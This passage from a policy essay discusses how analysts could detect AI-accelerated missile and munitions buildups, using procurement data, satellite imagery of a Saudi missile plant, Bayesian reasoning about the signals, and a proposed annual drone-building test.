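Military customers are starting with tasks that require little dexterity. *Robins Depot Adding Humanoid Robots for Aircraft Inspections* (South, 2026) reports that the humanoid robot Digit will join the drones and ground robots that inspect aircraft at an Air Force depot in Georgia. *The Air Force Bought a Dispatcher, Not a Humanoid* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) describes an 18-month award of about $2 million, whose goals are to have one person supervise at least five robots and to cut inspection time by up to half. Inspection is mostly perception, so success would be weak evidence that robots can build a missile. The number of robots per supervisor would still be useful to know, because it limits how often each robot can need help.

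Shipbuilding is a harder test. *HII Inks Agreements With GrayMatter, Path Robotics* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the warship builder HII has signed agreements worth up to $900 million over seven years with Path Robotics, which makes welding robots, and GrayMatter, whose robots sand and finish surfaces. Payment depends on performance, so HII will need records of what the robots complete. Welding sections that fit slightly differently each time, with few human interventions, would be better evidence of AI control than welding the same joint many times, which would be ordinary automation.

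Observers would learn more from whether robots can make wire harnesses than from either. A harness is the bundle of cables that connects a missile's electronics. Machines already cut, strip and crimp the wires, but Binder found none that could lay out a whole harness. The cables bend unpredictably, almost every design is different, and workers often have to plug in the ends where they can't see them. Epoch AI found early in 2026 that no robot had attempted the similar job of connecting the cables inside a desktop computer. An electrical test can check the finished harness, so a company would find it hard to exaggerate its robot's success.

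The strongest result would be one set of robots that made wiring harnesses for several existing missiles, took only hours to switch between them and rarely needed human help. This would be much more likely if AI control were the main obstacle than if hands and touch sensors were. A firm might instead replace the harness with rigid boards that plug together. That could save just as much labour, but analysts should record the saved hours as removed by redesign, because no robot has learned to do the wiring.

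Repairing a plant's machines may be the last physical job that robots take over. If a robot can only load a press, it stops when the press jams, and someone has to come in and clear the jam. Missile plants could therefore report how many hours they run with nobody in the building, and how often a breakdown ends such a run.

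## Tracking the signals before a buildup starts

A buildup may be well under way by the time a missile plant can run overnight without workers. A government that wants time to respond has to watch for earlier changes, such as a surge in machine-tool orders or land being cleared beside a rocket-motor plant.

A *leading signal* moves before the output of weapons rises. A *coincident signal* moves with it, and a *lagging signal* moves afterwards. The main signals usually come in this order:

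| Signal | Timing | Known gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers adopt AI tools and firms start hiring | Leading | No reliable figure |
| Firms order machine tools and long-lead parts | Leading | 25 to 51 months from order to delivery for critical US munitions |
| Builders start on a factory | Leading | About 20 months from cleared ground to possible production at a Saudi missile plant; 18 months from announcement to first aircraft at Anduril's Ohio plant |
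| Robots arrive | Leading or coincident | No figure for arms plants |
| The plant reports ramp results | Coincident | Firms rarely publish them |
| The military receives more weapons | Lagging | Last to move |

A state with enough stockpiled parts can also skip some of these steps, raising output for a while without ordering machines or clearing land. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Iranian Missile Production Infrastructure after Epic Fury* (2026) found evidence of underground activity at Iranian missile sites that the United States and Israel had bombed. This broadly fits a press report that Iran was assembling missiles from stockpiled components.

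Most early signals show that a buildup may be coming, but not whether AI is speeding it up. A state that wants three times as many missiles will probably need more machines and buildings whether or not its engineers use AI. Faster design also shows up early, but everyone expects it, so it doesn't help decide between the competing views. The best evidence for that, such as output per unit of installed capital, is available only once the new factories are running. Waiting for it leaves less time to respond.

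### Where to look

| Source | What it shows | How often | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO reviews and programme reports | Planned and actual dates for large US programmes | Yearly | Some data come from questionnaires that programme offices fill in, and offices may leave old dates in place |
| Official statistics on defence orders and shipments | The value of orders, shipments and backlogs | Monthly in the US | They give dollars, not missiles |
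| Procurement notices | New production lines, budgets and deadlines | As agencies publish them | Governments can classify them, and plans slip |
| Company filings | Investment, backlogs and new sites | Quarterly for listed US firms | Private firms publish little |
| Job advertisements | Which skills a plant wants, and where | Daily | One advert may stand for fifty jobs or none |
| Trade data | Imports of machines and materials | Monthly in most large economies | Military and civilian buyers share the same customs codes |
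| Satellite images | Cleared ground, new buildings and traffic | Up to several times a day | They don't show what happens indoors |

Official statistics arrive quickly. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Monthly Advance Report on Durable Goods Manufacturers’ Shipments, Inventories and Orders* (2026) came out less than four weeks after the end of May. In the first five months of 2026, orders for defence capital goods, which include missiles, aircraft and ships, were 44.3 percent higher than a year earlier, and shipments were 29.6 percent higher.

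The backlog helps show whether plants are keeping up. The Bureau's figures for all durable defence goods, a slightly wider category, imply that the backlog grew by about 10 percent in the year to May, while shipments in the first five months rose by 26 percent. Measured in months of shipments, the backlog therefore fell from about 15 to 13. Plants were working through their orders faster, but overtime, new production lines or higher prices could explain that as well as AI could.

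The category is also too broad to show what is happening to missiles, and the monthly figures are volatile. Orders for defence capital goods rose 26 percent in March and fell 3.4 percent in May. The survey is voluntary and doesn't use a random sample, so the Bureau can't calculate a margin of error. The survey also counts metalworking machinery as nondefence whoever buys it, so the data don't distinguish an order for a lathe to make missile casings from an order for one to make car axles.

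Procurement records can be much more specific. The Moscow Times' *Siberian Arms Plant Expanding to Produce High-Powered Explosives* (2025), citing Reuters, describes records of a new 15.5 billion rouble production line at a Russian explosives plant, due for completion in late 2025. A source called that date unrealistic, and the project fell behind schedule. Even detailed records may not show for certain what a plant will make. Reuters (2025) found strong evidence that the line would make the explosive RDX, but most of the experts it consulted didn't rule out another explosive, HMX.

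US contract records also have gaps. The Pentagon awarded $17.7 billion in fiscal 2025 through flexible agreements that bypass many of the usual purchasing rules. The Ronald Reagan Institute, a Washington policy group, notes that much of this money goes through consortia that provide incomplete data. An analyst may see a large award without learning which factory will do the work.

Job advertisements are harder to interpret now that AI can do some of the jobs. A firm that uses AI for design may advertise for fewer engineers just as it prepares to build more missiles. The mix of jobs advertised would therefore be a more useful signal than the total. Many new adverts for machinists and propellant workers, with few for designers, would suggest that a firm expects physical work to be harder to expand than design. The Institute's median of 26 days for an advert in defence-related industries indicates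 roughly how long jobs take to fill, but not which jobs firms are adding.

Satellite images cover countries that publish very little. CNN's *‘A new arms race’* (2025) combined them with maps and government notices to estimate that Chinese sites linked to missile production had added more than 21 million square feet of floor space since early 2020. Images can also reveal production problems. A declassified report in the CIA's public archive treats destroyed buildings on Soviet rocket-motor production lines as a sign that the Soviets were still struggling to make motors safely and reliably.

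Inferring output from floor space is harder. *What Satellite Imagery Can Tell Us About China's Military Build Up* (Dahm, 2026) showed that the Chengdu fighter plant had gained about 3.3 million square feet of manufacturing space by 2022. Estimates put its output at 100 to 120 J-20 fighters a year, or roughly one for every 30,000 square feet of the new space. If output per square foot later doubled, that might be a sign of better planning and control. But analysts would need to count the aircraft independently, because estimating output from floor space, as people often do, assumes a fixed ratio between the two.

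### A Saudi missile plant seen from orbit

The recent expansion of a solid-fuel missile plant near al-Duwadimi, Saudi Arabia, shows how much warning images can give. Workers mix the propellant, pour it into a motor casing standing in a pit, and let it harden, so the width of the pit limits the width of the missile.

Lair (2026), in *Saudi Arabia Expands Missile Production at al-Duwadimi*, reconstructed the work from commercial images:

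| Date | What the images showed |
|---|---|
| April to May 2025 | Crews clearing ground for a possible store and starting on a second building |
| Autumn 2025 | Concrete foundations, and a trench leading to a bunker |
| December 2025 | Casting pits 5 to 6 metres on each side |
| 18 September 2026 | Two nearly complete buildings, with blast walls going up beside one |

Lair and his colleague Michael Duitsman noticed the construction only in October 2026. Their team had followed the site for years, but they surveyed Saudi plants again only after missile wreckage in Yemen prompted them to. According to *Saudi missile plant expansion may produce more powerful missiles* (2026), a Reuters story reprinted by Ya Libnan, the new facility could be ready to start production by the end of the year. The researchers therefore had about two months' warning, compared with about 20 for someone who spotted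 the first cleared ground.

Twenty months slightly overstates the warning, because the cleared ground could have been for almost anything and little happened there until autumn. The casting pits were the first specific evidence, and they appeared a year before the possible start. Most of that year was lost because nobody was looking. Software that compared new images of known plants with old ones might recover much of that time, so AI could provide earlier warning of a buildup even if it also made the buildup faster.

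The purpose of the expansion is still uncertain, since the images are consistent with a bigger missile, a larger number of missiles, or both. Landay (2026), in *Saudi missile plant expansion may produce more powerful missiles, study says*, reports that the new casting building is at least twice as large as the one believed to hold the existing pits. Lair thinks it is probably for a longer-range missile, but he also points out that the new pits add capacity and that each might hold several smaller motors at once.

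The new building may take only 20 months, but comparing that with the plant's earlier history could wrongly suggest a speedup. *Saudi Arabia Producing Ballistic Missiles* (Lewis, 2021) reports that researchers identified the site in late 2018 and saw unambiguous signs of production in November 2021, about three years later. Those three years cover a whole new plant, starting when outsiders found it, while the 20 months cover an addition to a working plant, starting when the ground was cleared. Neither period starts from the decision to build, which satellites can't see, so neither is a full factory ramp duration.

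### The Reagan Institute's report card

The Ronald Reagan Institute already publishes yearly indicators. Its 2026 National Security Innovation Base report card grades the United States on ten subjects, from research to manufacturing. The grade for manufacturing capacity rose from D to D+, while the grade for defence modernisation, which includes producing new weapons quickly and in quantity, stayed at D.

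The report card tracks none of the four measures that would best show whether AI is shortening production: time from design to first article, test failures, factory ramp duration and robotic task coverage. Its main figure for speed is GAO's average of nearly 12 years for major programmes, which is slow to reflect recent changes. It also reports that the LUCAS drone went from concept to fielding in less than 18 months, but that is a single case.

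The grades are hard to use as a time series. The Institute calls them a "holistic" assessment, so two people with the same data might give different grades. It also says a subject may get a lower grade if nothing substantial has changed since the year before. A fall from C to D could therefore mean that production slowed, or only that it didn't improve. The advisory board includes a co-founder of Anduril and executives from other firms whose work the report card covers, so it has expertise but also an interest in the results.

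Still, the report card has regular funding, an audience and four years of editions, and it includes some useful numbers. For example, average delivery delays for the F-35 fighter grew from 61 days in 2023 to 238 in 2024. If the Institute added the four measures with fixed start and end points, analysts could use the numbers and ignore the letter grades.

### Combining the signals

Someone who starts with even odds between the intelligence view and the physical view can update them with each new observation:

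| Observation | Chance if intelligence binds | Chance if physical throughput binds | Odds on intelligence afterwards | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Firms design missiles faster | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.3 to 1 | 56% |
| A plant halves its ramp with no extra capital per unit of output | 0.5 | 0.05 | 12.9 to 1 | 93% |

Faster design barely changes the odds, but halving the plant's ramp-up time multiplies them by ten. If the plant took as long as usual to ramp up, the odds would fall to about 0.7 to 1, a probability of about 40 percent.

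These probabilities are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Someone who gave a halved ramp a 20 percent chance on the physical view, perhaps because toolmakers sometimes have spare machines, would finish at 76 percent instead of 93. So it is better to write the probabilities down before the results arrive, when nobody knows which numbers would support their view.

Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the observations are independent on each view, but signals from one programme aren't, because an excellent manager or a generous budget could speed up both the design and the ramp. In the extreme case, plants halve their ramps only when their designs were also fast. The halved ramp then already implies the faster design, so the final odds are 10 to 1, not 12.9 to 1.

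Counting the same event several times would distort the odds more. A company might announce its fast ramp in a press release and repeat it in a quarterly filing, and a satellite image might show lorries leaving the plant. If an analyst treated these as three independent observations, each with a likelihood ratio of ten, the odds would rise a thousandfold even though there was only one ramp. A second fast ramp by a different firm, making a different weapon with machines from another supplier, would add much more evidence than another report of the first.

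### Hidden plants and inflated claims

A state that plans a buildup has good reason to hide it. Parts of one North Korean missile factory lie inside a mountain, and Defense News (2025) reported that a new annex there had puzzled analysts. Analysts can also lose access to images because of another government's decision. During the war with Iran in 2026, the satellite company Planet Labs delayed new images of the Gulf by four days, then by fourteen, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. On 4 April it began to withhold them indefinitely. Shakil (2026) reported that the US government had asked all satellite imagery providers to do the same. Public analysts thus lost sight of the region's missile plants for months.

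Secrecy weakens the signals, but they are still useful. If images would miss half of all expansions, a clear image showing no construction still halves the odds that a state is expanding, while having no image should leave the odds unchanged. A government can put an assembly hall underground, but it still needs machines, magnets and propellant ingredients, and some of those purchases appear in other countries' trade data.

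A state can also use deception to look stronger than it is. Dahm suspects that China sometimes leaves new aircraft in the open because it wants people to talk about them. Large construction projects are harder to fake, but a state could build a hall and leave it empty. Dahm expects Chinese plants to be able to build 300 fighters a year from 2027, but says some of that capacity might sit unused.

Companies have reason to exaggerate because claims about AI attract investors and contracts. Suppose a company that hasn't halved its ramp has a 10 percent chance of announcing that it has, whether the bottleneck is intelligence or physical throughput. The total chance of such an announcement is then 0.55 if intelligence is the bottleneck and 0.145 if physical throughput is. The ratio falls from 10 to about 3.8, so even a small risk of false claims makes a press release much weaker evidence. An auditor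 could restore its value by checking the plant's records.

People who warn about a rival's buildup can also have something to gain. Dahm works for the Mitchell Institute, which belongs to the Air & Space Forces Association, and the same talk included a call for a larger US Air Force. The floor-space figures could still be right, but a forecast of 300 fighters a year deserves an independent check.

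Many civilian plants look the same as arms plants from outside. Casting pits and blast walls revealed the purpose of the Saudi building, but a drone assembly line needs neither and could fit in an ordinary warehouse. Analysts would do better to follow inputs with fewer civilian uses, such as warheads, fuzes and military explosives. A state that switched a working car or electronics plant to drones would also skip much of the construction that satellites can see, so the warning might be a few months instead of a year or two.

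The last difficulty is that yearly reports may be too infrequent to catch a change as it happens. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision, which rose from 1 percent to 26 percent between March and August 2026. A survey run every January would not have picked up any of that rise until 2027.

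Factories change more slowly than software, so they can be tracked with less frequent reports. If a plant takes three years to ramp up to full output, yearly reports will cover the ramp at least twice before it ends. If ramps shrink to ten months, a plant could go from a decision to full output between one report and the next. Analysts would then need figures every two or three months, at least for machine orders, ramp progress and robot use. Firms already have these figures, so the obstacle is getting them to report. Chan and colleagues find the same problem in AI research, where much of the key evidence exists only inside the companies. They propose standard reports to governments and outside auditors, and a similar rule could cover government-funded arms plants.

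### A standing test

Governments could also measure AI's effect directly by paying teams to build the same piece of hardware every year, some with AI and some without. A small unarmed target drone would be a good choice. It needs a machined engine, a wire harness, flight software and test flights, so it includes most of the work that goes into a missile at a fraction of the cost.

The rules would stay the same from year to year:

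- Each year, ten new teams get the same requirement, budget and access to machines.
- A draw decides which five teams may use the best AI on the market. The other five use a set of tools that the organisers froze in the first year.
- The clock runs from the first day of design until a team has delivered 30 drones that pass a fixed acceptance test.
- Teams log every hour spent waiting for machines, parts and test slots, and every hour that robots work unaided.
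- The organisers keep earlier designs secret, so that neither the teams nor the AI can copy them.

Requiring 30 drones forces each team to buy tooling, deal with suppliers and find out why some units fail, whereas a single prototype would reward fast design and manual skill. The logs would also provide the four measures on a small scale.

The organisers should declare the threshold for a warning before the first team starts. They might choose to issue one if the teams without AI take, on average, at least 1.5 times as long as the teams with it. Suppose that about two thirds of similar teams finish within 0.74 to 1.35 times the typical time. If AI made no difference, a gap that large would occur by chance only about once in 60 years. If AI made teams twice as fast, the test would trigger a warning about 94 percent of the time.

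A second comparison could show which input was holding the teams back. Five more teams would work without AI but with twice as much machine time. If the extra machine time shortened the work more than AI did, that would be evidence that physical throughput was the tighter limit for this product. If neither helped much, the logs might show another cause of delay, such as suppliers who took months to answer.

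The test has weaknesses. As in METR's trial with programmers, some people may not want to work without AI. The organisers could give the comparison teams an older model instead, but would then measure only the progress since that model. Building thirty drones also wouldn't show how much AI would speed up a factory that makes thousands. And the test would show what AI makes possible for one country's engineers, not what a rival is doing. It would mainly help analysts estimate how much warning to expect from the signals they already watch. If the teams with AI halved their time on tooling and early production, a newly cleared field in another country would deserve a quicker response.

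### False alarms and late warnings

Even good signals will produce many false alarms if buildups are rare. Suppose one state in 20 is starting a buildup in a given year, and a set of signals catches 90 percent of buildups but also flags 10 percent of the states that are merely modernising. Out of 1,000 cases, the signals would produce 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so an alarm would be right only about a third of the time.

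It may still make sense to respond. If acting on a false alarm costs F, and missing a real buildup costs L, acting is the better choice when the probability of a buildup is above

F/(F + L)

If a late warning would be nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 10 percent, and an alarm that is right a third of the time is easily good enough. If responding is so burdensome that a false alarm would be as bad as a late warning (F = L), the threshold is 50 percent and the same alarm isn't good enough.

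Early warning matters because defences take so long to produce. At current lead times, a government that waited to order extra interceptors until a rival's new missiles reached their units might not receive them for two to four years. AI could shorten that wait too, but only if the defender's own factories could use it.

A false alarm wastes money on unneeded weapons and also provokes the rival. Suppose one government misreads a storage building as a sign of a buildup and orders twice as many missiles. The rival's analysts then see machine-tool orders, construction and hiring, and correctly conclude that a buildup has begun. If the rival responds by building more weapons, the first government faces the buildup it had feared. Landay reports that the Saudi expansion could fuel a regional missile race. Chan and colleagues describe a worse possibility, in which a state expects AI to turn a rival's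 modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and threatens or attacks the rival first.

It helps to match the response to the probability of a buildup. Buying more images, asking the other government for an explanation, or sending an auditor to check a company's claim costs little and provokes nobody, so even a 5 percent chance might justify it. Ordering long-lead parts for interceptors costs more, but the government can use the parts later if the alarm proves false. A large order for new offensive missiles should require much stronger evidence, because the rival is likely to respond with a similar order.

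Governments need to decide on these steps in advance. Chan and colleagues make the same point about a sudden acceleration in AI research, which they expect to move faster than normal policymaking. A government that started debating its thresholds only after seeing the casting pits at a plant like al-Duwadimi would have about a year to agree on them, order weapons and receive them.
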